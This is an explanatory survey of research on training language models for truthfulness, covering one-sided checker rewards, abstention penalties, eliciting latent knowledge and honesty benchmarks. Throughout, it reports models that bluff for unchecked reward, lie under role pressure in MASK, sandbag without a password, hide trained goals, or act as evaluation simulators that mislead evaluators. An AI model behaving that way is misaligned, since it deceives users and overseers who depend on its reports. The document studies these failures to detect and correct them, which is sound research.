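Besides programs, Bottman and Oblomkov used logic puzzles that give some facts and rules and ask whether a conclusion follows. A model could earn b by claiming, without a valid proof, that the conclusion followed. It could earn r by saying that the conclusion did not follow and listing everything that did. A checker could verify both answers here, but the researchers deliberately left one unchecked. They also used school mathematics problems, for which the unchecked answer was "I don't know".

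On programs and puzzles, the "honesty" score is the share of buggy programs that a model calls buggy, or the share of puzzles without a valid proof that it identifies as lacking one. This measures whether the verdict is true, so a model could score well without believing what it says.

The rule predicted the outcomes well. No run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse, which Bottman and Oblomkov define as 20% or less on this measure, and every run at 0.8 or below did. Runs slightly below 1 could collapse or recover, because the model's success rate, p, changes during training. As bluffs replace attempts, the remaining attempts succeed more often, and if p rises fast enough, the true verdicts recover.

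To test this explanation, they compared the checker with a lottery that gave the reward r at random, at the model's starting success rate, whether or not the supporting evidence was valid. Both gave the same average reward at first, but only the checker's average reward rose as the model improved. In nine matched pairs of puzzle runs below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed, while five of the checker runs ended with at least 60% true verdicts. On the easier puzzles, at a starting ratio of 0.95, training with the checker raised p from 0.77 to about 0.87. This took the ratio past 1, and all four runs recovered to between 68% and 85%.

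Before they had the results for harder puzzles at a ratio of 0.92, the researchers recorded a prediction that each run with the checker had a 4% to 13% chance of recovering and that every lottery run would collapse. None of the three checked runs recovered, and all three lottery runs collapsed. This makes the explanation more credible than a curve fitted afterwards would, though there were only three runs of each kind.

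There are two complications with the programs. The table gives the final results for the coding model above and for Phi-3.5-mini, another small model, after 100 training steps (200 for Phi at a ratio of 1.25).

| pr/b | Buggy programs called buggy (coding model, Phi) | Correct programs called correct (coding model, Phi) |
|---|---|---|
| before training | 66%, 65% | 80%, 74% |
| 0.95 | 0%, 3% | 100%, 100% |
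| 1.25 | 39%, 49% | 97%, 94% |
| 2 | 74%, 66% | 79%, 78% |
| 3 | 93%, 87% | 45%, 52% |

At a ratio of 1.25, both models ended below where they started, although the rule favours true verdicts. They had fallen much further early in training, the coding model to 0% and Phi to 7%, and were still recovering when training ended. The early dip occurs because half of the programs are correct. Training strengthens the answer "correct" on those programs, which also makes the model more likely to call buggy programs correct. This effect fades once the model's answers on the correct programs stop changing.

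High payoffs for finding bugs cause a spillover in the other direction. At a ratio of 3, the reward for finding bugs was high enough that the models often reported bugs in correct programs, calling these programs correct only 45% and 52% of the time. Bottman and Oblomkov had estimated from measurements before training that this would begin at a ratio of about 2.2. A developer who looked only at results on buggy programs would have thought that the highest payoff worked best.

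All the models were small (1.5 to 3.8 billion weights), and each result for programs comes from a single run. The researchers also left out a step that many developers include by default, which divides each answer's advantage over the group average by the spread of rewards in the group. They calculate that this step would move the threshold, but they did not train any models with it. The exact threshold may therefore differ in other training runs, but the basic incentive should remain, because it requires only that one answer's reward is guaranteed and the other's is not.

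### What the model still represents

A model that stops giving true verdicts may have changed its beliefs or only its answers. Bottman and Oblomkov tested which on the easier logic puzzles. They fitted a probe to the model's activations before reinforcement learning, and it predicted with 99% accuracy whether a conclusion followed. They then applied the probe, without refitting it, to ten models that had collapsed.

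These models now answered that nearly every conclusion followed. But given one random puzzle where the conclusion did follow and one where it didn't, the probe would still score the first higher 92% to 99% of the time. The researchers conclude that the models still represented the truth but had stopped reporting it, so they call the behaviour bluffing.

However, training had shifted the probe's scores for puzzles whose conclusions did not follow. With its original cutoff, the probe now classified 55% to 98% of these puzzles as ones whose conclusions did follow, in agreement with the models' false answers. Someone who treats the probe's classification as the model's belief would conclude that the belief had often changed along with the answer.

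The safer claim is that the models kept the information that separates the two kinds of puzzle. New probes, fitted separately to each collapsed model, were at least 97% accurate. Whether this information amounts to a belief depends on what a belief is, and Hofweber and colleagues argued that representing something is not enough. The researchers also fitted their probes using the right answers, which a developer with a one-sided checker would lack for the cases that matter most.

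The result still complicates training for truthfulness without access to beliefs. The puzzle checker worked perfectly, and the models kept the information they needed to answer correctly. They learned to say the opposite because one answer earned reward without being checked. A faulty truth reward can therefore create a gap between what a model believes and what it says, the very gap it was supposed to make irrelevant. A developer who doesn't know the right answers might then have to examine the model's internal states to notice the gap.

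### Repairing the reward

The most direct remedy is a better checker, even an imperfect one. If a short briefing cut the share of raters who think the Great Wall is visible from the Moon from 70% to 40%, the truth would earn 0.6 and the myth 0.4. Partial testing can help with programs in the same way. Suppose tests catch half of the bugs, and a verdict of "correct" earns nothing when they catch one. A bluff then earns b/2 on average, so a model with a success rate of 70% does better by looking for the bug, even if both verdicts earn the same reward.

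However, this works only if the model can't predict which bugs the tests will miss. If it can, it may get full reward by reporting only the bugs that the tests would catch and calling the other programs correct. A better checker makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be just as predictable.

If a developer can't improve the checker, they can adjust the rewards. Bottman and Oblomkov recommend measuring p on the model itself and keeping pr/b comfortably above 1, but below the point at which the model starts reporting bugs everywhere. Measuring p requires programs known to be buggy, which the developer can make by planting bugs in correct ones. Bottman and Oblomkov also suggest giving a large reward for confirmed answers at first and reducing it once the model has improved. On the harder puzzles, models trained this way ended with 78% to 82% true verdicts, compared with 20% to 47%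 for models trained with the lower reward from the start.

AI systems can also help human checkers. Wen and colleagues list several ways to do this, including having an AI system break a task into parts, write tests, criticise an answer or debate it with another AI system. They point out that most studies of these methods had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors, the kind a model would learn to exploit. An AI assistant could have told the students about tests they had not thought of. But an assistant that shares the raters' misconceptions won't correct them, and one that is much weaker than the model may miss its tricks, as the small judges did in the experiments by Qiu and colleagues.

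A stricter remedy is to reward only answers that come with evidence a checker can verify. Bottman and Oblomkov did this on the logic puzzles, where either answer can have such evidence. When a conclusion did not follow, the models answered correctly in 90% to 99.5% of cases throughout training. With programs, however, only the answer "buggy" can earn a reward, so the model has no incentive to label any program correct. When the researchers trained the coding model on buggy programs alone, it learned within 30 steps to label every correct program buggy.

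Many factual claims are like "correct" in this respect. A model can support the claim that a chemist won a prize by quoting a record of the award, but it will seldom find a document showing that she never won another. If training rewarded only certified answers, the model would have no reason to say that she won no other prize, even if that were true.

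## What does the reward do to honest mistakes?

Suppose a user on an insurer's website asks the assistant how long they have to sue after an accident. The law allows two years, but the assistant says one. It may have believed an out-of-date guide, or it may have read the law correctly and said one year anyway because training had rewarded it for discouraging claims. A truth reward gives the same score in both cases, because the checker compares the answer with the law and ignores what the assistant believed.

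Critics can object that penalizing honest mistakes is unfair to a sincere speaker, or that the score doesn't distinguish mistakes from lies. A more practical worry is that training on true answers can teach a model to state things it doesn't know.

### Breaking a rule without being to blame

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of when models should decline to answer, begins with a similar question about a legal deadline. A friend who has only watched a lot of lawyer shows should say "I don't know". A friend who has just filed their own case in the same court might reasonably answer. A corporate lawyer who handles billion-dollar mergers may break professional rules by answering outside their field. All three might give the same answer, so whether giving it was wrong depends on more than whether it is true.

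Philosophers disagree about which rule governs flat statements of fact. One proposal is that people should assert only what is true. Timothy Williamson's influential proposal, which Zong and colleagues draw on, is that people should assert only what they know. A more lenient proposal requires only a belief that the speaker has good reason to hold. The rules give different results for a friend who names a deadline:

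| How the friend came to name it | Truth rule | Knowledge rule | Justified-belief rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| read it in the statute, correctly | kept | kept | kept |
| guessed, and was right | kept | broken | broken |
| read it in an official leaflet with a misprint | broken | broken | kept |
| lied, and the real deadline was different | broken | broken | broken |

A plain truth reward enforces the truth rule, so it rewards the lucky guess and penalises the friend who trusted the leaflet. Defenders of the truth and knowledge rules usually reply that someone can break a rule without being to blame. For example, we wouldn't blame a driver for breaking the speed limit if their speedometer was faulty and they had no reason to suspect the fault.

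This reply works well for training, because a low score doesn't imply blame and the developer wants the assistant to stop telling people they have one year, even if it says so sincerely. Fairness matters more when a regulator punishes somebody for the falsehood. Evans and colleagues would hold the developer responsible if it built a careless system, or the person who instructed the system if they caused the falsehood. If a third party's bad information misled the system, they think the falsehood was probably not negligent and that nobody should be punished.

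Penalising honest mistakes doesn't have to discourage a model from stating its best guess. An assistant that relies on mostly accurate leaflets loses points for the few that mislead it, but it can't tell in advance which those will be, so it still scores best by saying what it believes. This stops being true if its beliefs are so poor that it would score higher by ignoring them.

### Ignorance and deceit need different remedies

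Suppose 10% of the assistant's answers about deadlines are false. The truth score is the same whether the assistant is ignorant or lying, but the fix depends on which it is. If the assistant is ignorant, the insurer can give it the current statutes or train it to admit when it is unsure. If it is lying, the statutes won't help, and the insurer has to find out what rewarded the lies.

The insurer can recover some of this information with further tests. It can check whether the errors mostly shorten deadlines, whether they disappear when the assistant is given the statute, and whether they disappear when shorter deadlines no longer save the company money. These tests don't require reading the assistant's beliefs, but they take extra work, and the reward still corrects both problems in the same way.

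A false answer may also have a cause other than ignorance or deceit. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights on answerable and unanswerable questions, including some that were unanswerable because a necessary document was missing. Just before a model wrote its first word, the researchers compared its strongest tendency to start answering with its strongest tendency to start admitting ignorance. Given one random question of each kind, the models leaned more towards answering the answerable one about 81% of the time. But they still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, with averages for individual models ranging from 11% to 41%.

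Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small set of components in each model. Components in earlier layers pushed towards answering, and those in later layers pushed towards abstaining, often too weakly. A small classifier using these components' activity was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the models at deciding whether to answer. The researchers therefore describe such errors as failures of control, not of knowledge.

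The classifier's success suggests that the models sometimes had useful information about their own ignorance and failed to act on it. Teaching them more facts would not fix that failure, and neither would removing a motive to lie. But these results don't show that the models "knew" every one of those questions was unanswerable, because a signal can be informative on average and absent in the cases where the model goes wrong.

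### Teaching a model to state what it does not know

Developers can train a model to be truthful by showing it questions with correct answers and adjusting its weights to make those answers more likely. Even if every answer is true, this can go wrong by rewarding the model for asserting things it has no grounds to believe. This happens, for example, if the training data gives an obscure chemist's birth year as 1912 and the model has never learned when she was born.

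One such example might just teach the model a fact about the chemist. But thousands of them share a pattern, a question about when someone was born followed by a specific year, and that pattern is easier to learn than thousands of separate facts. The model may then give a specific year even for people it knows nothing about. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave this explanation in a 2023 talk. Examples can also teach the model to withhold what it knows, if the people writing them say "I don't know" to questions the model could answer.

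Researchers call a plausible falsehood of this kind a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new information first reduced hallucinations and later increased them.

In a later test, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025, *TruthRL*) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on correct answers, then tested it on four sets of factual questions without letting it look anything up. Its average share of wrong answers rose from 53.1% to 75.2%. The model had declined 14.8% of the questions before training and declined none afterwards, which accounts for about two thirds of the increase. The rest came from a fall in correct answers, from 32.1% to 24.8%. For Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, wrong answers rose from 61.4% to 78.7%.

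When Llama could read retrieved documents, the same kind of training raised its rate of wrong answers only from 54.1% to 58.9%, and also raised its rate of correct answers. This fits the explanation, because the documents often supported the answer the model was learning to state. However, the comparison mixes training questions the model could already answer with ones it couldn't, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the unknown facts.

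Reinforcement learning avoids part of this problem because it strengthens only answers the model produced itself. A model that never guesses 1912 never gets a reward for saying it. But if it guesses correctly by chance, the reward strengthens that answer just as it would if the model had known it.

### When guessing pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0. If a model has a credence of c in its best answer, the expected reward is c points for giving that answer and 0 for abstaining. Guessing therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining, even if the model is only 1% sure.

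Kalai and colleagues prove that when only correct answers count, guessing has a higher expected score than declining to answer, whatever the model believes about the right answer. They call the proof trivial. As an example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so even a random guess scores higher on average than declining to answer.

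They also examined ten popular tests of language models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit but might still score an honest "I don't know" below a flawed answer. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so the tests can encourage guessing even if no training run uses them directly.

Better training data would not remove the problem. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in a model's pre-training text appear only once, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern that would let it infer the ones it didn't learn. But *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the paper, says that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain.

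To make abstaining worthwhile, a developer can charge L points for a wrong answer while still giving 0 for "I don't know". The expected score for answering is then

c × 1 − (1 − c) × L = c − L(1 − c).

This is above zero when c is greater than L / (1 + L). If the developer wants the model to answer only when its credence is above some threshold t, they can set L / (1 + L) equal to t and solve for the penalty:

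L = t / (1 − t).

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. (Kalai and colleagues print it as 2, but their own formula gives 3.) The expected scores are:

| Credence in the best answer | Expected score for answering | Score for "I don't know" | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 − 3 × 0.40 = −0.60 | 0 | abstain |
| 0.75 | 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0 | 0 | either |
| 0.90 | 0.90 − 3 × 0.10 = 0.60 | 0 | answer |

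As before, the penalty doesn't change which answer is best, only whether the model should give it.

A developer can also set the 75% threshold with a reward instead of a penalty, by giving 0.75 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), which develops the same argument, points out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the threshold in each question, much as the instructions for some school exams include the penalty for a wrong answer.

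The 2026 paper tested this idea on four leading models from late 2025, using 4,326 short factual questions. To reduce errors, the researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. But with 1 point subtracted for each wrong answer, the method raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28. The other three models showed the same pattern.

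The researchers then told the models how answers would be scored. All four abstained more as the penalty rose, but they were too confident to abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, each model's ordinary answers had a negative average score, so it would have scored higher by never answering.

### Training models to abstain

Wei and colleagues built the threshold into the reward in their TruthRL method. A correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. The researchers compared this reward with one that gave abstentions and wrong answers the same low score. The table shows average results on the four sets of questions, again without documents.

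| Model and reward | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama, same score for abstentions and errors | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Llama, TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen, before training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen, same score for abstentions and errors | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen, TruthRL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

The training algorithm, like the one in Bottman and Oblomkov's study, strengthens answers that score above their group's average. If abstentions and errors get the same score, an abstention is never above average, because it ties with the errors when every guess is wrong and scores below average when any guess is right. TruthRL scores abstentions above errors, so an abstention in a group of wrong answers is strengthened, and the model learns to abstain on questions it keeps getting wrong.

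Compared with the other reward, TruthRL lowered Llama's rate of correct answers by 5.7 percentage points and its rate of wrong answers by 42.8 points. That is better if wrong answers do real damage, but it might not be if the user can easily check a suggestion. When Llama could read documents, it gave fewer wrong answers and more correct ones after TruthRL than before training, but the other reward led to more correct answers than TruthRL did. On CRAG, one of the four sets, TruthRL cut wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised correct answers from 48.8% to 56.6%, while the other reward raised correct answers to 60.3%.

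*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) reports less success with reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B to follow a confidence threshold stated in the question, and tested it at two thresholds not used in training, 65% and 85%. Before training, it answered 79.4% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, and got 42.9% of those answers wrong. The four versions of the training reduced the error rate to between 22.1% and 31.0%, but the models answered far fewer questions. Their average scores stayed close to zero, the score for never answering. The results varied so much between runs that the researchers could not tell which version was best.

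A penalty teaches a model to abstain only if the model sometimes abstains during training. Terven and colleagues subtracted the threshold from the score of every answer, right or wrong. If every sampled response to a question is an answer, this lowers all the scores equally and leaves their ranking unchanged, so the algorithm cannot learn from them that abstaining would have been better.

They had better results when they left the answering model alone and trained a separate selector to estimate whether each answer was correct. The selector let through more TriviaQA answers than a filter based on the original model's own estimates (30.9% instead of 20.2%), and a smaller share of them were wrong (14.5% instead of 23.0%). But its ability to recognise mistakes only partly carried over to NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. There, 43.0% of the answers it let through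 were wrong, and it scored worse than never answering.

The automatic grading was also too strict. In one of the researchers' reviews, a human reviewer with help from ChatGPT judged that the program had wrongly marked 40 of 150 sampled responses as errors. The sample was not representative, so this doesn't give the overall error rate, but such mistakes do more harm when the penalty is harsh. A model that loses 3 points whenever a checker fails to recognise its correct answer may learn not to answer questions it could get right.

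### Abstaining too often and hedging

A model that never answers makes no honest mistakes, just as "No comment" counts as truthful on TruthfulQA. Zong and colleagues measured how much useful information a model can withhold by abstaining. When a model declined a question, they asked for its best guess anyway and checked whether it was right.

When told to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain, GPT-5 mini answered only 29.0% of the questions. It declined 87.7% of the questions it would have got wrong, but also more than half of those it would have got right. Given the same instruction, an older version of Llama answered only 0.2%.

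Zong and colleagues then combined three instructions. They asked the model to state its confidence, gave it principles such as not making assumptions without evidence, and announced scores of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". If the model's chance of being correct is c, its expected score for answering is 2c − 1, which exceeds 0.4 only when c is above 70%. GPT-5 mini now answered 56.4% of the questions and kept 80.8% of its correct answers, but 35.5% of the answers it gave were wrong. A well-calibrated model that followed the 70% threshold would get less than 30% wrong. Ranking answers by stated confidence worked slightly better for GPT-5 mini, but the combined instructions worked better for the other two models.

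Training can also make a model too cautious outside the subjects it was trained on. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, tested R-Tuning, a method that fine-tunes a model to express uncertainty about questions it gets wrong. After they trained Llama3-8B on fill-in-the-blank facts, its accuracy on TriviaQA questions fell from 68.4% to 26.3%, largely because it now treated many questions it could answer as beyond its knowledge.

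An and Xu's own method kept accuracy at 61.7%. The model answers each question ten times and marks each answer "sure" or "unsure". A program groups answers with the same meaning, and rewards "sure" if at least five answers agree and "unsure" if fewer do. This part of the reward compares the model's stated confidence with its own consistency instead of with the facts, so it comes closer to rewarding honesty than truth. But by itself, it would also reward a model for giving the same false answer ten times and marking it "sure", so An and Xu added a reward for correct answers.

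A model can also abstain insincerely. "I don't know" is one of the unchecked answers that Bottman and Oblomkov studied, and a checker that rewards it can't tell whether the model lacks the answer. If the reward for abstaining is high enough, a model might learn to say "I don't know" to any question that takes effort.

A hedged answer, such as "It might be one year, but I'm not sure", falls between a flat answer and "I don't know". The way a checker scores hedged answers can reopen the loophole. Suppose the checker counts a hedged answer as correct if it contains the right deadline, and as an abstention if it doesn't. With a credence of 0.60 and a penalty of 3, a flat answer has an expected score of −0.60, "I don't know" scores 0, and a hedged answer has an expected score of 0.60. The assistant should then hedge everything it says, and users would learn nothing from its hedges.

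Yang and colleagues use this kind of scoring to measure accuracy. They count any response that contains the correct answer as correct, even if the model also says that it can't answer. That is reasonable for checking whether training has damaged a model's knowledge, but it would be a poor reward. Scoring hedged answers exactly like unhedged ones has the opposite fault, because it doesn't reward the model for warning the user.

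A proper scoring rule avoids both problems if the model states a probability. Kalai and colleagues object that stating probabilities can produce unnatural sentences, such as a claim to be 1/365 certain of somebody's birthday. They note that a model can also give a less precise answer, such as "sometime in autumn". A checker would then have to decide how much credit a vague but true answer deserves.

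### Penalising only negligent falsehoods

Evans and colleagues propose a standard that would excuse some mistakes without asking what the speaker believed. It would penalise only negligent falsehoods, which are statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. They want evaluators to consider three factors:

- the information that the system had access to;
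- how well contemporary AI could understand the topic;
- the standards of evidence that apply, which may differ between fields.

Suppose the insurer's assistant had the current statute and gave the deadline as one year, while nine of ten comparable assistants that read the same text gave the right deadline. Its answer was then negligent, especially since people expect care with legal deadlines. The answer would not have been negligent if a misprint in the official text had misled all eleven assistants. By comparing the assistants, we can judge what this one could reasonably have been expected to recognise without examining its beliefs.

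By design, the standard doesn't depend on why the assistant made the statement. A lie about the deadline and a careless misreading of the statute are equally negligent if comparable systems would have noticed the error. Evans and colleagues expect this to prevent lies as well, because a system that knowingly states an obvious falsehood also fails to take reasonable care. The standard therefore still treats many honest mistakes like lies, but no longer the unavoidable ones.

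A statement can count as a negligent falsehood even if it turns out to be true, as a lucky guess might. Evaluators often can't be certain what is true, so Evans and colleagues have them judge whether a statement was too likely to be false when the system made it. Even a statement that is more than 50% likely to be true may fail if the system sounds much surer than the evidence allows. In this respect, the standard is closer to the justified-belief rule than to the truth rule, but it doesn't depend on whether the speaker held the belief.

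If a developer turns this standard into a reward, the reward should excuse a mistake only if the evidence supported the answer. It should still penalise an unhedged guess that any competent system could have recognised as a guess. Suppose the reward instead gave 0 for any false answer that comparable systems would also have got wrong, and 0 for "I don't know". A system could then guess without penalty again on questions that no system can answer.

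Comparing a model with its contemporaries becomes less useful the further ahead of them it is, because the comparison excuses more of its avoidable falsehoods. Suppose a model far ahead of all others says that a new battery chemical is safe at 80 °C, and a battery containing it catches fire. If no other system could have predicted the fire, the comparison excuses the false statement, even though the model may have had everything it needed to recognize the danger, or may have recognized it and lied.

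Evaluators could instead give ten fresh copies of the model the same laboratory data, plenty of time and a reward for finding faults in the claim. If nine copies predicted the fire, the original should have recognised the danger too. This test still uses only behaviour, but it works only if the copies try their best. If the model has a reason to hide the danger, its copies may have the same reason. If they hid it too, evaluators would hold the original to a lower standard.

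To apply "should have known", evaluators therefore still need to establish something about the inside of the model, but it is what the model was able to recognise rather than what it believed when it spoke. For the insurer's assistant, they can largely do this with records of which documents it had and with tests of similar systems. It is harder when the model has to rely on information stored in its weights, because it may not have retained what was in its training text, or may have retained it but have difficulty retrieving it. For the battery model, the best evidence might be an internal warning signal of the kind that Nguyen and colleagues looked for. Evaluators would then have to decide whether a signal that the model failed to act on counts as something it should have known.

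## Does a model trained on checkable truths become honest elsewhere?

Developers can reward true answers only on questions that somebody can check, but people will also ask a model questions that nobody can check. A perfect record on the checkable questions is weak evidence of how the model will answer the rest, because rules that produce the same answers on checkable questions can produce different ones elsewhere.

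### Two rules with the same score

Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with a model that learns to judge computer programs. An engineer labels each program in the training data as correct or buggy, and all the labels are right. The model can earn full reward either by saying whether the program is correct or by saying what the engineer would conclude. The two answers differ only when a program has a bug that the engineer can't see.

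Suppose the programs calculate interest for a bank, and two models can both spot every bug. One is honest and the other is an evaluation simulator.

| Program | In training? | Engineer's verdict | Honest model says | Simulator says |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| works as intended | yes | correct | correct | correct |
| crashes if an account is empty | yes | buggy | buggy | buggy |
| pays interest twice if two transfers arrive in the same millisecond | no | correct | buggy | correct |

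Both models notice the double payment. The simulator also expects the engineer to miss it, so it calls the program correct.

Labelling another million programs would not separate the two models if the engineer labelled them all correctly too. A better engineer would help up to a point. If she catches the double payment and adds that program to the training data, a model can no longer earn full reward by predicting the first engineer. But it can still do so by predicting her, and it will then call programs correct when they have bugs that she would miss.

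Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed the general problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge. The task is to train an AI to report what it knows, however training has shaped its internal workings. "Latent" facts are ones that the people asking can't observe directly. An AI can know them without having private data. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that streams its camera and laser-scanner readings to a human. The human can't interpret the laser data, so the drone may have a much better idea of the shape and distance of nearby objects.

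### What the impossibility theorem shows

Theorem 5.1 dealt with evaluators that make learnable mistakes in training. Theorem 5.2 concerns an evaluator that makes none, and it has three conditions:

- The reward follows the evaluator's best guess about the right answer.
- The evaluator is never wrong in the training situations but is wrong in at least one situation outside them.
- The training strategy is indifferent between all agents that choose the best policy in every training situation. In other words, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

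Under these conditions, the training strategy may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The proof describes an agent that has an accurate model of the world and aims only to match the evaluator's verdict, in training and everywhere else. In training, the verdict is always the answer the evidence best supports, so this agent gets as much reward as an honest one, and the training strategy could produce it. When the evaluator is wrong, the agent gives the evaluator's answer while believing a different one. Friedl and colleagues treat this as a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

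The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. The proof relies heavily on the third condition, that training could produce any agent with full reward. Given that condition, we only have to show that an evaluation simulator gets full reward. Real training algorithms are not equally likely to find every model that scores well, because they start from a pre-trained model and change it in small steps, which makes some solutions easier to reach. But developers who don't know whether honesty or simulation is easier to reach can't rule out the simulator. They might be able to tell the two apart with feedback based on the model's internal states, which Friedl and colleagues hope other researchers will try.

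Training might favor the honest model because its task is simpler. Both models must find the double payment, but the simulator must also work out that the engineer would overlook it. Training might instead favor the simulator, because a language model has already had a great deal of practice at predicting what people write, including when they are mistaken. A model might also follow neither rule consistently, judging familiar kinds of program for itself and predicting the engineer's judgment on the others.

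Experiments would have to settle this. Friedl and colleagues offer only theory, and ask for studies of how honest behaviour carries over from easy questions to hard ones. For one such study, researchers could follow their example and plant bugs that ordinary engineers miss. They would train two copies of one model on easier programs, rewarding one for correct verdicts and the other for something unrelated to truth, such as tidy formatting. Whenever a copy said that a program with a planted bug was correct, the researchers would ask it to repair that program. A copy that repaired the bug it had just denied would look like an evaluation simulator, while a copy that couldn't find the bug would probably have made an honest mistake. Comparing the two copies would show whether the truth reward made a difference.

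### Better informed models that still lie

Companies' existing models provide less direct evidence. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 of them on 1,500 examples designed to separate lies from mistakes. Each example has a claim with a known answer, a prompt that pressures the model to say something false, and neutral questions about the same claim. Wang and colleagues reproduce one in which the model has to play a staff member on Joe Biden's re-election campaign. A voter asks whether Biden kept his promise to cancel $10,000 of student debt per person, and insists on a plain yes or no.

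Ren and colleagues ask the model about the claim three times without pressure to establish what it believes. For yes-or-no claims, they add two indirect questions. A second language model works out which answer each reply gives, and a program compares the answers. If the model consistently says in its neutral replies that Biden broke the promise but tells the voter "yes", the program records a lie. If the neutral replies conflict, the program records that the model has no belief about the claim, and nothing the model says under pressure counts as a lie. Evasive replies never count as lies. The researchers also labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time.

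Of the ten models with listed rates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6% of examples, and Grok 2 most often, in 63.0%. GPT-4o lied in 44.5%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may behave quite differently.

The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, which is 73.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This overstates the model's honesty, because evasions and missing beliefs count as honest. None of the models that Ren and colleagues compare was openly honest in more than 46% of the examples.

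Ren and colleagues then ranked 27 models by the computing power used to train them, and compared this ranking with rankings by accuracy (how often a model's beliefs were true) and by honesty. The correlation was +0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty, where +1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse order. Models trained with more computing power therefore tended to have true beliefs more often, but also to lie in more of the examples.

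The correlation doesn't show that learning more facts makes models lie, because part of it could come from the scoring. Suppose a small model has a consistent belief on 40% of the claims and a large model on 80%, and each contradicts half of its beliefs under pressure. The small model then lies in 20% of the examples and the large one in 40%, so the small model gets the higher honesty score, although both are equally likely to lie when they have a belief. Large models may also be better at playing the roles that many of the prompts assign. Ren and colleagues left out obvious fiction and chose cases where the false statement could plausibly deceive somebody, but some readers will still think that models were following instructions in some of the cases the benchmark counts as lies.

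The correlation also doesn't isolate the effect of truthfulness training. Computing power mostly measures how much pre-training a model had, and the 27 models came from several companies that fine-tuned them in different ways. Ren and colleagues think the differences in honesty probably come from such design decisions. To learn what a truth reward does, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the rest of the training the same.

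Most leading models of the time scored well on truthfulness benchmarks, yet they often lied under pressure, so a good record on plain factual questions does not guarantee honesty in other settings. However, every claim in MASK has a known answer. A fact-checker could penalise the false "yes" to the voter as easily as a false answer to a plain question, and a developer could add such prompts to the training data. MASK therefore tests whether models that answer plain questions truthfully stay honest under pressure. A failure to do so is easier to fix than a failure to carry honesty over from checkable questions to uncheckable ones.

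### Training for honesty on unrelated subjects

Wang and colleagues trained models for honesty directly. They wanted methods that would work where nobody can check the model's answers, so they ruled out any training data that required knowing the right answers in their tests. They allowed examples of honesty on other subjects and measured how far the effect spread. Their five test settings used Claude models, and in three of them they had first fine-tuned the model to lie or hide what it knew.

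| Setting | What the model does | Evidence that it knows better |
|---|---|---|
| MASK | states falsehoods while playing a role | it answers correctly without the pressure |
| Harmful request | picks wrong answers when the user seems to intend harm | it picks the right ones when the question is neutral |
| Missing password | gets mathematics problems wrong | it solves them when the prompt contains the password |
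| Coded instruction | denies knowing what a coded instruction says | it follows such instructions in other replies |
| Hidden goal | denies a goal that its training gave it | unusual prompts can get it to reveal the goal |

The training examples placed a deceptive instruction in the prompt. In one, the model plays a car mechanic told to play down urgent safety problems. When a user asks whether it has deceptive instructions that could harm people, the model learns to say yes and describe them. In other examples, the model has already told a driver that a grinding noise from the brakes is normal, and it learns to admit that this advice was not honest.

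These examples avoid much of the difficulty of labelling honesty. The developer puts the instruction to deceive in the prompt, so they know the model has that information and can recognise an honest answer about it without looking up anything about brakes or reading the model's activations. The researchers added an instruction to be truthful, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 write the honest answers, and removed the added instruction before training.

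This training raised the average honesty rate across the five settings from 27% to 52%. Adding a prompt that asked for complete honesty raised it to 65%. Training the same models on code, ordinary instructions or web text had a clearly smaller effect, so the improvement did not come merely from further training disrupting a fragile tendency to lie.

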